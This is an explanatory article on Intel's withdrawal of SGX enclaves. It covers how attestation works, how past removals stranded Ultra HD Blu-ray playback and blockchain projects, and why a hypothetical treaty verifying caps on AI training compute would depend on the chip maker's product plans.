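# Intel's withdrawal of SGX and the dependence of AI verification on chip makers' product plans

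## What do enclaves and attestation do, and where does the chip maker come in?

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a feature of some Intel processors. It lets part of an application run in an enclave, a protected region of memory that, by design, neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can read or change. It also lets the machine prove to someone far away which program is running there. Intel removed SGX from its consumer processors some years ago and is now withdrawing it from servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the last chips to include it will be Diamond Rapids, an upcoming generation of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors. SGX's successor is Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

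Some proposals for verifying limits on AI would use hardware of this kind, because it could let one party check another's computers without seeing what is on them. Such a scheme depends on the chip maker's product plans as well as on cryptography, even though the chip maker has not signed the agreement.

An enclave is protected in two ways. Inside the processor, access controls block all other programs, including the operating system, from accessing the enclave's data. When that data leaves the processor for the memory chips, an encryption engine scrambles it. Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) stress in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that encryption protects the data only outside the processor. The access controls alone separate one enclave from another.

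SGX and TDX are both trusted execution environments, which are protected places to run code. SGX protects part of one application, while TDX protects a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual computer with its own operating system.

Either way, the user still has to rely on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Intel's *Platform TCB* includes in this base the processor hardware, the microcode (low-level instructions that Intel can update after sale), the system firmware and its settings, and some supporting software. Updates can change most of these, but not the circuits or the cryptographic keys in the chip's fuses, which are fixed at manufacture.

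### Two states and a cap on training runs

Suppose two states make a ten-year agreement that caps the number of arithmetic operations either may use to train any one AI model. Each state wants to check that the other is complying, but neither will let foreign inspectors read its training code, data or models.

The two states write a small checking program together. It runs in an enclave on the inspected state's servers, reads the records of what the training hardware did, and reports only whether the inspected state kept the cap. The inspected state can study the source code beforehand to check that the program reveals nothing else. SGX offers the verifying state assurance that nobody has rewritten the program to report "kept" every time.

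The example assumes that two problems have been solved, because they would arise with any company's chips. An enclave protects the program but does not ensure that the records are true, and a server that the inspected state hides produces no evidence. A real agreement would need to address both problems.

### One attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a chip gives a distant party signed evidence of what code it is running and in what state. This evidence is called a quote.

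Both states first compute and record a hash of the agreed program, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. When the inspected state's server loads the program into an enclave, the processor computes the hash again over what it actually loads. Intel had to build this measurement into the silicon, but the step needs nothing further from the company. The measurement reflects the enclave only as the server loaded it, and *SinClave* (2023), a research paper on enclaves, points out that a remote verifier cannot observe changes the enclave makes to itself later. The two states therefore need a checking program that cannot take in new code once it has started.

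Next the verifying state sends a fresh random number, so that the inspected state cannot pass off last month's answer as today's. The program does its check and requests a report from the processor. The report contains the measurement, version information about the trusted computing base, and a field that the program fills in, here with the random number and the answer. Only software on the same machine can confirm that a report is genuine, so the verifying state cannot yet check it from abroad.

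A second enclave, called the Quoting Enclave, converts the report into a form that other machines can verify. It confirms that the report came from the same machine and signs it with an attestation key. The signed result is called a quote. Intel wrote and supplies the Quoting Enclave, and must replace it if someone finds a flaw in it.

A signature helps only if the verifier knows whose key made it, and the Quoting Enclave generated its own attestation key on a machine that belongs to the party being verified. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a data-processing product that uses SGX, explains each link in the chain of trust that lets the verifier identify the key.

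The chain begins in the factory, where each processor receives two root keys: a sealing key, which protects stored data and which Intel does not know, and a provisioning key, of which Intel keeps a copy. The processor can derive a certification key from the provisioning key and the identity of whoever signed the enclave requesting it. Only an enclave signed by Intel gets the key that Intel has certified, because a different signer produces a different key. The Intel-signed enclave then uses the certification key to sign the attestation key.

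Intel uses its own copy of the provisioning key to derive the same certification key and issues a certificate for it. An intermediate Intel key signs that certificate, and Intel's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. The verifying state obtains the root certificate once and keeps it. It can then check the signatures linking Intel's root to this chip, the chip to its Quoting Enclave, and the Quoting Enclave to the program and its answer.

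The owner of a server with several processors has to register it with Intel before Intel will certify it. The processors need a common identity, and Johnson and colleagues describe how they generate shared keys at random when the owner first sets the machine up, so Intel cannot already have those keys on file. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data centres using TDX, describes a procedure first designed for SGX that requires registration even for a server with a single processor. The owner must register again after adding or swapping a processor, and after any security update that changes the platform's firmware. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how the service also checks that the processors and their trusted computing base are in good standing before it issues a certificate. If a processor in the inspected state burns out in year six, the owner will need a replacement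 that still has the feature, and Intel must still be willing to certify the machine.

A genuine chip may still have a known security flaw, so the verifier's last step is to compare the versions in the quote with Intel's current list of patched versions. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes what else the verifier needs for this: the patch information, the chip's certificate, and lists of certificates that Intel has revoked. All of it traces back to Intel's root key. The comparison produces a status. "UpToDate" means the machine has the latest patches and no known advisory applies. "OutOfDate" means it lacks some of those patches. "ConfigurationNeeded" means it has the patches but the owner must change a hardware setting, for instance by turning off hyper-threading, which runs two streams of instructions on one processor core.

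Intel lets any party verify a quote and decide which checks to make. It also provides software for storing the verification data locally, so the verifying state does not have to contact Intel at each inspection or tell Intel whom it is inspecting. But Intel currently sets the stored data to expire 30 days after download.

Intel repairs flaws through a process called TCB recovery. It issues a patch and updates the verification data so that verifiers can see which machines have the patch. Intel aims to do this twice a year, and its tracking page, *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, lists five rounds between February 2024 and February 2026. In each of the recent rounds, Intel offers the new data on the day it discloses the flaws and makes that data the default twelve months later. For instance, the data from August 12, 2025, became the default on August 12, 2026.

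Intel's reason for such grace periods is that declaring every unpatched machine out of date at once could cut off a large share of a service's users. That is sensible for a company with customers to keep, but the default would let the inspected state run a machine with a published vulnerability for up to a year and still pass attestation. The two states would have to write their own deadline into the agreement.

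### Roadmap dependence

Intel fuses the keys and builds the measuring circuits into each chip once, and it cannot remove them from chips it has already sold. The scheme also needs Intel to supply certificates for new and repaired machines, patches, fresh verification data and replacement processors for as long as it runs.

Roadmap dependence is the condition of a scheme that works only while a vendor keeps making, selling and servicing a particular feature. (A roadmap, in the industry's usage, is a company's plan for its future products.)

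Whether the vendor is honest is a separate worry. According to Sharemind, the verifying state must trust Intel to store its signing keys and its copies of the provisioning keys securely, use them only as documented, and release only trustworthy enclaves. With those keys, Intel could in principle certify a quote that no real enclave produced. A state that regards Intel as an arm of its rival will care a great deal about this risk.

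But an honest company can change its plans. Intel once told customers on a support page that there were "currently no plans to deprecate" SGX on the supported Xeon Scalable processors. That may well have been true when Intel published it, but it did not commit the company to keeping SGX.

Ordinary security flaws are also a separate problem from a product's withdrawal. A flaw breaks the guarantee while the product continues, and a patch usually fixes it. The five rounds of TCB recovery cover 24 disclosures across SGX and TDX, so anyone who uses these features should expect flaws routinely. But the patches have to come from the vendor, so once Intel stops patching a chip, the next serious flaw in its microcode will never be fixed.

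One way to isolate the dependence on Intel's product plans is to assume that Intel is honest and that nobody ever finds a vulnerability in SGX, then ask what could still leave the verifying state without a usable answer in year eight.

### Dropped, redesigned, priced up, no longer serviced

Intel could drop the feature from new processors. Existing machines would keep working, so the two states would notice nothing at first. But when the inspected state opened a new data centre or ran out of spare parts, it would find that the chips on sale could not run the checking program.

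A redesign is harder to notice than a withdrawal, because the name stays the same and the program still runs while the guarantee changes. When Intel extended SGX to servers with several processors, it wanted larger enclaves and less delay. In exchange, according to Johnson and colleagues, the server version no longer detects when an attacker with physical access alters the contents of memory or puts old contents back. A cloud customer who mainly fears malicious software may accept that tradeoff. It is a more serious problem in the two-state example, because the party under suspicion owns the building and so has physical access to the servers.

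Intel could also make the feature more expensive, either by keeping it only in a costlier product or by charging for a service that the feature needs. As a small precedent, Intel's original attestation service required a commercial licence from anyone verifying enclaves in production, according to Sharemind. Governments can afford a higher price more easily than most customers can, so this is probably the change least likely to end an agreement between states, though they could quarrel over it.

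Intel could also stop servicing chips that still work. The processor would go on measuring and signing, but nobody would certify a repaired machine or renew the 30-day data. Intel has already closed one such service. Under its original form of attestation, the verifier had to send each quote to Intel to be checked. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* now lists that service as discontinued. In its notice, Intel explained that many of the products that used the service had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes, and that it had chosen to concentrate on newer ones. On the page that tracks TCB recovery, Intel similarly warns that it may leave processors off the list once their servicing period ends, and may not evaluate whether they are protected against new flaws.

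A company can keep servicing a feature for years after dropping it. *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Intel's decision, puts the end of the promised security updates for SGX in the early 2030s. A ten-year agreement signed in December 2026 would run until December 2036, after those updates are due to end.

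## What did Intel remove, when, and why?

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with Skylake, its sixth generation of Core processors for personal computers. Around 2021, it stopped including SGX in new consumer chips and added it to its mainstream server processors. Its October 2026 announcement ends SGX on server processors too. Intel has now withdrawn the feature twice, with very different amounts of notice and probably for different reasons.

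### The consumer chips

Intel gave notice of the first withdrawal in its datasheets, the technical documents it writes for companies that build machines around a processor. The datasheets for the 11th and 12th generations of Core processors list SGX as deprecated. Deprecation is a vendor's notice that a feature is being withdrawn, and it may come before, with or after the removal. In this case the notice and the removal came together, so when a software company learned of the change from a datasheet, the chip it described already lacked SGX.

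The cutoff is slightly unclear because Intel used the name "11th generation" for different designs, including Tiger Lake for laptops and Rocket Lake for desktops, and some of its advisories on SGX flaws still list that generation. Being listed there does not show that every chip sold under the name can run an enclave. Anyone who depends on a particular 11th-generation machine would need to look up the individual model.

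On Intel's support forum, a user called Virgil2019 observed that 11th-generation processors no longer had SGX, wrongly added that server processors lacked it too, and asked whether Intel was going to give up the technology. An Intel support employee replied that "we cannot comment on future roadmaps" but that server processors still supported SGX, including the 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors, then the latest. The employee did not dispute that the 11th generation lacked SGX.

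Intel's datasheet lists SGX as deprecated without giving a reason, so explanations for the consumer withdrawal are largely inference. One possible reason is weak demand. Few programs on personal computers used enclaves, and the best-known use was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. The timing fits this explanation, since Intel dropped SGX where few customers used it while adding it where cloud companies could sell services based on it.

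Security flaws may also have contributed to the removal. Researchers had broken SGX repeatedly by 2021, and each flaw meant work for Intel. Fixes for personal computers have to reach millions of owners, often through the companies that made the machines, and few of those owners use SGX. But if flaws had been the main reason, Intel probably wouldn't have extended SGX to its most important server line at about the same time as it dropped the feature from personal computers. Weak demand is the better-supported explanation, although the evidence for it is circumstantial.

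### What Intel told server customers

Intel removed SGX from its consumer chips but said it had "currently no plans" to deprecate SGX on its server chips. The statement appeared in a support article titled "Will Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Be Deprecated on Intel® Xeon® Scalable Processors?" Intel reviewed the article on January 25, 2022, but the statement may not have been in it on that date.

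The sentence applied to "the supported" Xeon Scalable processors, which most naturally means chips that already had SGX, and Intel has not removed the feature from those. On that reading, the sentence did not cover future processors, which someone planning a system for 2030 needed to know about.

Intel's article referred readers to a post by Anil Rao, an Intel vice president, for more information on SGX's "role", rather than its future. The post, *Rising to the Challenge*, presented SGX as a breakthrough in confidential computing, which means protecting data while a computer is working on it. Rao wrote that companies had long been able to encrypt data on disks and networks, but that protecting data in use had been harder until Intel launched SGX.

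In January 2023 Intel launched its 4th-generation Xeon processors, which introduced TDX. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that TDX built on SGX but did not replace it, and that Intel had described TDX as an additional choice. Intel was still selling SGX, and improved it by increasing the standard enclave size on most of the new models. Dark Reading, another trade publication, described SGX as widely used. It also reported that Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft executive, considered SGX to have been critical so far to the confidential computing services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

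Most buyers could not yet get TDX, so for a while SGX was the only Intel technology of this kind that an ordinary server customer could buy. Intel explained on a support page that selected cloud providers had received custom 4th-generation processors with TDX enabled, and that it planned to make TDX generally available with the 5th generation and Xeon 6.

Over the next two years, Intel put more of its new work into TDX. It closed the original SGX attestation service on April 2, 2025, but SGX continued on servers because Intel's newer products already used the method that lets customers verify quotes themselves. In a post that year, Intel still included SGX among the solutions "available today", but the new development was TDX Connect, which extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to attached devices such as Nvidia's AI chips.

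Intel gave no hint in its marketing that it would withdraw SGX. Its 2026 security report (Intel, 2026) listed application isolation with SGX alongside virtual machine isolation with TDX. Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026), prepared for a trade show, advertised "market leading" SGX and TDX in Xeon 6+, a server line that launched on June 1, 2026. Intel's newsroom text about the same processors described both features as security "built into silicon". Intel announced the end of SGX four months after the Xeon 6+ launch.

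None of this was necessarily dishonest, since the slides were about Xeon 6+, which does have SGX. But Intel may well have decided to withdraw SGX by then. Chip makers settle the main features of a server processor long before they sell it, and the technology site Wccftech expects Coral Rapids, the Xeon line after Diamond Rapids, in mid-2028 or sooner. A processor on that schedule was probably well into development in June 2026. Intel has reason to keep advertising a feature until it announces the withdrawal, so a customer who wants early warning would do better to watch which features Intel is still developing. Even that would have been unreliable in January 2023, when Intel was enlarging enclaves and launching TDX at the same time.

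### The announcement of October 9, 2026

Intel announced its decision to end SGX after Diamond Rapids on a Friday, in a newsroom opinion piece about the growing momentum of confidential computing and the company's sharpened focus. It has promised to support existing platforms into the early 2030s. It has also prepared a guide for developers who need to move from SGX to TDX and to confidential containers, which package an application to run inside protected hardware.

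Diamond Rapids is not yet on sale, and its launch is set for 2027. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, reported in November that two exhibitors had shown the processors at a supercomputing show, one of them in a running server. Intel did not show them itself.

If Coral Rapids follows in mid-2028, Diamond Rapids will be Intel's newest design for between six and eighteen months. That period could be shorter. Wccftech, citing comments by Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expects Intel to bring Coral Rapids forward because AI agents have increased demand for server processors. Older chips usually remain on sale after a new generation arrives, so SGX machines will still be available after Coral Rapids launches, but buyers who need SGX will have to choose an older design.

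Intel has already changed its plans for this last generation once, cancelling a version of Diamond Rapids with eight memory channels (the connections through which a processor reads and writes memory) to concentrate on the sixteen-channel version. Anyone who wants the newest processor with SGX will therefore have to buy the larger platform, even if their work doesn't require it.

Server customers have had much more notice than consumer software companies did. They know about the removal before the last generation with SGX has launched, and they have a named successor, a migration guide and a rough end date for security updates.

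### Why servers are losing SGX

Intel attributed the withdrawal to the way customers use the cloud, according to the French trade publication LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). Tom's Hardware similarly reported that Intel wants to concentrate its confidential computing work on TDX and expand it for cloud customers, businesses and AI agents. Antipov explains the decision more fully, but mostly in his own words rather than by quoting Intel, so his account is partly interpretation.

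Antipov thinks the main problem with SGX is the work of adapting applications. Developers have to decide which parts of a program need protection, separate them from the rest and work within the enclave's restrictions. That can be worthwhile for a small, critical component, such as one that holds cryptographic keys, but it is much harder to justify across thousands of virtual servers. With TDX, a customer can usually move existing software over unchanged.

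Intel had made much the same argument before the withdrawal. It says on its TDX support page that in most cases customers do not need to change their application's code, and SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that cloud customers could often turn the protection on with a simple setting. Intel was promoting TDX when it made this claim, but the difference between SGX and TDX follows from their designs. It gives cloud providers a reason to prefer TDX, because they can rent protected machines to customers who have never written an enclave.

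Cloud providers have adopted TDX. Antipov lists TDX services from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud, and support from the software companies Red Hat, Canonical and VMware. He considers this adoption one of Intel's main arguments for ending SGX. The adoption is good evidence that suppliers wanted to offer TDX, but weaker evidence about what their customers preferred, because Intel gave the large cloud providers TDX first and so helped create the pattern it now cites.

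LeMagIT goes further and interprets the decision as Intel's implicit admission, nine years on, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. AMD, Intel's main rival in server processors, had designed its own protection to cover whole virtual machines. The comparison is reasonable, and Intel's new strategy brings it closer to AMD's approach, but the admission is LeMagIT's inference.

AI probably made it easier for Intel to decide to withdraw SGX. Large models run mainly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors, so protecting only the central processor leaves much of the work exposed. Intel is developing TDX Connect to protect the link between the two, and Antipov reports that Intel is working with Nvidia to coordinate the protections on each side. Intel is also adding encryption meant to withstand quantum computers and improving attestation for TDX. If it did all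 of this for SGX too, it would have to maintain two sets of features for overlapping groups of customers. Avoiding that extra work is a plausible motive for the withdrawal, but this is an inference.

These reasons have little to do with what a verifier needs. Intel has chosen to build for the cloud market, where customers want to move large existing systems without rewriting them, while the two states in the earlier example want a small program that both can read line by line and would accept some extra programming work to get it. Antipov warns that organisations that use SGX to check particular software components will have to rethink their designs and make sure that TDX still meets their requirements.

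A simple lack of demand explains Intel's consumer decision better than its server decision. SGX had users on servers, and Microsoft had built services on it. Server demand may have been weak only relative to TDX, or Intel may have expected it to become so. Usage figures for both features over time could show whether SGX use was shrinking or had stayed stable while TDX overtook it.

Security flaws may have made SGX harder to keep, but they are a poor explanation for replacing it with TDX, because TDX has them too. Intel's recent rounds of TCB recovery covered both. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended an attack called Wiretap, in which someone with physical access places a device on the connection between processor and memory and works out the data from the encrypted traffic. The new version, TEE.fail, worked on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors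 and on Xeon 6, the generations in which Intel introduced TDX. Intel (2025) responded that its protections were still not meant to stop physical attacks of this type, so customers who move to TDX have no promise of protection from them.

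## What happened to systems that relied on SGX in consumer processors?

Intel removed SGX from its consumer chips about five years ago, and the people hurt most were those who played Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC. Server customers still have SGX, so nobody knows yet how well they will manage without it.

Like the verifying state in the earlier example, the film studios needed a program to behave in an agreed way on a computer owned by someone they did not trust. An enclave let the player decrypt the film without exposing the keys to the PC's owner.

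### How a film disc came to need an Intel processor

Ultra HD Blu-ray discs hold films in 4K, with up to four times as many pixels as ordinary high-definition Blu-ray. The licensing company AACS LA told the US Copyright Office in a 2018 filing that the film industry had insisted on significantly better copy protection for 4K films. The Blu-ray Disc Association, the industry body behind the format, had challenged AACS LA to meet or exceed the studios' requirements. After two years of work, AACS LA launched AACS2 in September 2015, with its own licences and "robustness rules", which govern how well a player must resist tampering.

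To sell a player, a company has to sign a licence and then pass outside review, for which AACS LA's *License AACS* lists certification testing by an authorised body and a two-step consultation with an authorised robustness consultant. Software for PCs also had to pass the Blu-ray Disc Association's own licensing process. In December 2016, the Taiwanese software company CyberLink (2016) announced that its PowerDVD player was the first and only software player to have passed it.

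The product followed in April 2017. CyberLink had worked with Intel during PowerDVD's development, and in the announcement Jeff Lawrence, who ran Intel's media and content protection business, said that SGX made it "feasible for content owners to securely release more high quality video" (CyberLink, 2017). Intel itself was therefore promoting this use of SGX about four years before it dropped the feature from new consumer chips.

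To play the film, buyers needed a 7th-generation Core i5 or i7 processor with Intel's built-in graphics, a compatible disc drive, and a motherboard and display that supported HDCP 2.2, which encrypts the picture on its way to the screen. Several companies made suitable drives, motherboards and displays, but only Intel made the processor.

It is not entirely clear whether the rules required SGX by name. In October 2021, PowerDVD Moderator wrote on CyberLink's customer forum that a licensed software player had to protect the video with "a hardware enforced method" and that SGX was the only one available. On this account, the rules required a kind of protection that only Intel's product provided. But the news report *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (Brinkmann, 2022) listed SGX itself among the requirements, and CyberLink often described them the same way. The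 moderator's version is probably closer to the actual rules, because it is more specific and comes from a company that had gone through the licensing process.

Someone with a new PC could not play the disc, whichever way the rule was worded. But if the rule named a required property, another company could have met it with a different product, whereas if it named SGX, the industry would have had to rewrite it first.

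### From "keep your old processor" to no playback at all

CyberLink said in *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* that it was no longer feasible to support the discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. Its first response was to suggest that customers keep using 7th- to 10th-generation Core processors and check every Windows or Intel driver update for SGX support before installing it. Brinkmann reported that CyberLink also advised against moving to Windows 11.

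SGX needed compatible drivers and firmware as well as a processor that supported it, and Intel was phasing out support in all three. A routine update could therefore remove the feature from a computer someone already owned. In its help pages for PowerDVD 22, CyberLink warned that even older computers might stop playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs after recent driver and Windows updates.

Holding back updates is a poor way to keep an enclave secure, because the updates customers were now supposed to distrust also fixed SGX's flaws. A film studio might tolerate some old, unpatched players, since the worst outcome is a pirated film. But in the two-state example, the verifying state would see the status "OutOfDate" and have to decide whether to trust the machine at all.

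Customers also got conflicting advice about which processors were safe to keep. CyberLink recommended the 10th generation, and Intel put the cutoff at the 11th in a support article it reviewed in April 2022. But in *PowerDVD unable to play UHD-BD video*, Dell told customers that Intel recommended against using SGX on Comet Lake, a 10th-generation design, because Intel no longer supported it there. Intel's article is better evidence of which chips had the feature. Still, someone who bought a 10th-generation Dell on CyberLink's advice might have found that Dell regarded the playback failure as "working as designed".

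Keeping an old processor worked for only a few years. By November 2023, CyberLink had stopped supporting Ultra HD discs in PowerDVD 20, 21 and 22 and in its subscription version, PowerDVD 365. In a notice shared on a Blu-ray forum, the company called this "a tough decision" and said that it would also end the related online authentication. One forum member, Ruined (2023), listed what a viewer would now need to play a disc legally, including an old version of PowerDVD and an outdated version of Windows with automatic updates turned off, and concluded that it was not worth the trouble. On another forum, whatever_gong82 reported in *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray* that an update on January 25, 2024, ended playback in PowerDVD 22 Ultra.

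CyberLink then announced that, as of April 2025, playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs was "no longer possible on Windows PC platforms", even with the older processors it had once told people to keep. Intel had closed its original SGX attestation service on April 2 of that year. The timing suggests a connection, though CyberLink may have had other reasons. CyberLink had asked users to go online the first time they played an Ultra HD film, which would be consistent with checking the enclave remotely before releasing the keys. If PowerDVD used Intel's service for that check, the closure would have stopped playback even on processors with working SGX circuits.

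Licensed playback on PCs had lasted from April 2017 to April 2025. CyberLink had sold lifetime licences for PowerDVD 17 for up to $99.95. The discs still worked in standalone players and in games consoles with a suitable drive, so viewers could buy another machine to watch their films.

### Who could have changed the rule?

The Blu-ray Disc Association and AACS LA had the most direct power, because they could have accepted weaker protection on PCs or approved a new hardware method. Intel controlled the processor that PC playback needed and was also a founder of AACS LA, the organisation behind the copy-protection system, along with Microsoft, Disney, Warner Bros. and four other companies. Intel therefore had a chance to arrange a replacement before it withdrew SGX, though it could not have forced the studios to accept one.

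Some customers hoped that PowerDVD could switch to Intel's full-memory encryption, which was arriving in newer chips. That alone would not have solved the problem, because the encryption protects data only outside the processor. It would have hidden the film from a thief who took the memory chips, but not from the PC's owner, who controls which programs can read the memory.

A different kind of hardware protection might have worked. Netflix was already streaming 4K films to Windows PCs with protections that did not depend on SGX, and it continued to do so on newer processors. But someone would have had to build a disc player around such a method and get it certified. CyberLink's April 2025 statement is good evidence that nobody had done this, or at least that no such player was on sale.

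Low demand is the most likely reason no replacement appeared. What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* pointed out that relatively few PCs even had disc drives, so the change was unlikely to affect many people. The studios could keep selling discs to owners of standalone players. AMD would have had to develop and certify a new feature to win a small group of film enthusiasts. CyberLink had the strongest reason to want a replacement, but it couldn't make the processor or change the rule.

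The studios could leave the rule unchanged because they lost very little by withholding a film from a PC that failed to meet it. Two states would find that much harder. If the inspected state's new servers could not produce a quote, the verifying state would have to either treat honest behaviour as a violation or go without evidence. Either choice would damage the agreement, so both states would have a stronger reason than the studios did to approve a substitute, but they would need one that already existed.

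Several readers who commented on Brinkmann's report said that unlicensed software could still copy or play the discs on machines without SGX. By then, the SGX requirement had locked out paying customers with new PCs but had done little to stop people willing to break the copy protection.

### Networks of strangers' machines

Phala is a blockchain project that pays people to contribute their computers, which it calls workers, to a shared network. Customers can run programs on these workers without knowing who owns them. Customers did not have to trust a worker's owner, because SGX protected their data from the owner and proved that the worker was running the expected software.

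When Intel dropped SGX from its 11th generation of processors, Lister asked on Phala's forum, in *Intel SGX & 11th gen CPUs*, whether the project had a roadmap and what it planned for the "miners", as participants also call the people who run the workers. Another user replied that Intel had discontinued SGX only on consumer processors and had not abandoned it. The reply was correct but did not cover Phala's plans.

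Workers that were already running kept their SGX circuits, but people could no longer join with a new consumer PC. They could buy an older processor or use a server, which usually costs more and is less likely to be in someone's home. A network that moved to servers could keep its security design but would probably have fewer independent owners, many of them professionals. The move would also only postpone the problem, since servers are losing SGX too.

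Proof of Elapsed Time used SGX for a narrower purpose. It is a way for computers on a blockchain to agree on whose turn it is to add the next batch of records, and Intel developed it for the software that became Hyperledger Sawtooth, an open-source platform for building blockchains. Bitcoin settles the same question by making computers race to solve a puzzle, which uses a great deal of electricity. Proof of Elapsed Time replaces the race with a lottery:

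1. Each computer asks a program in its enclave for a random waiting time.
2. The computer waits for that long.
3. The first to finish adds the next batch, along with signed evidence from the enclave that it drew the time fairly and really waited.
4. The other computers check the evidence before they accept the batch.

Without the enclave, a dishonest owner could claim the shortest waiting time in every round. SGX lets everyone else verify that the owner has not tampered with the lottery.

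Sawtooth's users had more alternatives than PowerDVD's. They could run the same lottery on server processors with SGX, or use Sawtooth's simulated version, which needed no special hardware. The simulated version keeps working if some computers crash, but it lacks the protection against cheating by owners that SGX was there to provide, so it suits organisations that already trust one another.

A third option was to replace the lottery with a voting method that needs nothing from Intel. Sawtooth supports one called Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, in which the computers exchange messages until enough of them agree on the next batch. It tolerates dishonest members as long as they make up less than a third of the group. The members have to know who is in the group, and the number of messages grows quickly as more join, so the method would not suit a large network open to anyone.

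Phala could not have made the same switch, because voting cannot show that a machine's owner has kept a customer's data private. Members can vote on the order of records because they all see the same records, but they cannot see what happens inside another member's machine. The two-state scheme is closer to Phala in this respect, since the verifying state wants to know what happened on a computer that its rival will not let it inspect.

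### Services that ran SGX on their own servers

The consumer withdrawal did not affect services that used SGX only in data centres, such as the messaging app Signal. When someone joins, Signal can compare the phone numbers in their address book with those of its users to help them find friends. It does this in enclaves on its servers to keep the address book hidden even from Signal's staff. The phone checks the enclave's quote before sending the numbers.

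The phone can check a quote with ordinary software, so it does not need SGX. Most phones have never had an Intel processor. Signal's users had nothing to replace when Intel removed SGX from PCs. Signal did need servers with SGX, but it chose and paid for them itself, and Intel was still making server processors with the feature. Microsoft's SGX services on Azure were in a similar position because customers could use them from any computer.

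Much of the difference comes from who owned the machines. CyberLink depended on hardware that millions of people had chosen, mostly without thinking about SGX. It could recommend a 10th-generation processor, but it could not make anyone buy one, nor could it stop Windows from updating. Phala could at least pay people to use suitable hardware. An organisation with its own servers can buy spare parts, test updates before installing them and replace everything on a schedule.

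Owning the machines did not protect a service once Intel withdrew SGX from servers too. Signal and Microsoft avoided the consumer withdrawal because a second Intel product line still had SGX. This gave them time, but they still depended on Intel, and the October 2026 announcement affects exactly the machines left unaffected by the first withdrawal. Sawtooth's voting method offers more lasting protection because it does not require an enclave. Signal has designed a different service to spread its trust across several makers' hardware.

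PowerDVD had neither kind of alternative. Its rule apparently allowed any adequate hardware method, but only one had approval. Two states that wrote "a trusted execution environment" into their agreement instead of "SGX" would not have to renegotiate the text, but they would still lack a working replacement when they needed one unless they had already tested and accepted a second product.

In the two-state example, the inspected state would own its servers, as Signal does, and could stock up on processors while Intel still sold them, but it might not want to. PowerDVD's customers searched for old chips and put off updates because they wanted the check to succeed and the film to play. An inspected state that no longer wanted the cap could let its SGX machines wear out, buy the newest servers and truthfully blame Intel for the missing quotes.

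## Did SGX on servers keep the guarantees it had on consumer chips?

Services such as Signal kept working after Intel dropped SGX from consumer chips because they ran on servers, where Intel still offered a version under the same name. But the server version had lost most of its ability to detect physical tampering with an enclave's memory, for reasons rooted in SGX's original design.

### The original design

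Intel designed the first version of SGX assuming that only the inside of the processor was safe. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes an attacker who controls all the software on the machine and can also read the memory chips, change their contents, or replace them with an earlier copy.

Encryption alone does not stop a replay attack, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of encrypted memory. The attacker does not need to be able to read the memory to record it and write it back later, and the processor will still decrypt it because it was valid when recorded. Gueron calls replay protection critical because an attacker could otherwise record the memory of a forged enclave and swap it in for a properly loaded one. The forged program would then run while the processor reported the identity of the legitimate one. In the two-state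 example, the verifying state would receive a quote with the correct hash, but the answer would come from the forged program.

To prevent this, Intel put a memory encryption engine between the processor and the memory chips. According to *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors*, no widely deployed processor had offered this kind of protection before. By default the engine covers 128 MB of memory. Enclaves can use 96 MB of that, and the rest holds the engine's own records.

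The engine works on lines of 64 bytes, the unit in which the processor reads and writes memory. Each line has a counter that changes whenever the processor writes to the line. It also has a tag, a 56-bit checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key held in the engine. The tag depends on the line's encrypted data, address and current counter value.

If an attacker alters the data, the tag no longer matches. Restoring old data with its old tag also fails, because the counter has since changed. But the processor has no room for millions of counters, so it stores them in ordinary memory too, where an attacker could restore the old counter along with the old data and tag.

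Intel protected the counters with a tree of more counters. Eight counters fit in one line, and the tag on that line depends on a single counter one level up. The counters on that level are grouped and protected the same way, and so on up the tree, so each level is one-eighth the size of the one below. The top level takes up 4 KB and never leaves the processor. To replay one line, an attacker would have to replay every counter above it, including one at the top that they cannot reach.

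When a check fails, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller. The machine hangs until someone restarts it, and the restart generates new keys. An attacker can therefore make only one guess per restart, and Gueron estimates that a successful guess would take about two million years on a machine built for the purpose.

### Why Intel dropped the tree

An idealised tree shows how the overhead grows. Each level has one-eighth (1/2^3) as many entries as the level below, until a single counter remains. A region of 128 MB (2^27 bytes) contains 2^21 lines of 64 bytes (2^6 bytes) each, so the tree needs seven levels.

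Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors, its first for multi-processor servers to have SGX, each support 512 GB of enclave memory. That is 2^39 bytes, or 2^33 lines of 64 bytes, so the integrity tree would need eleven levels.

Protecting 4,096 times as much memory adds four levels to the tree, and each level can require another trip to the memory chips when the processor reads a line it does not already hold. Intel's real tree is shorter than the idealised one because it stops at the 4 KB kept on the chip. Even so, by Gueron's count, a single read can require six lines from memory: the data, its tag, its counter and three further levels of counters. With the same 4 KB on the chip, protecting 512 GB would raise that to ten.

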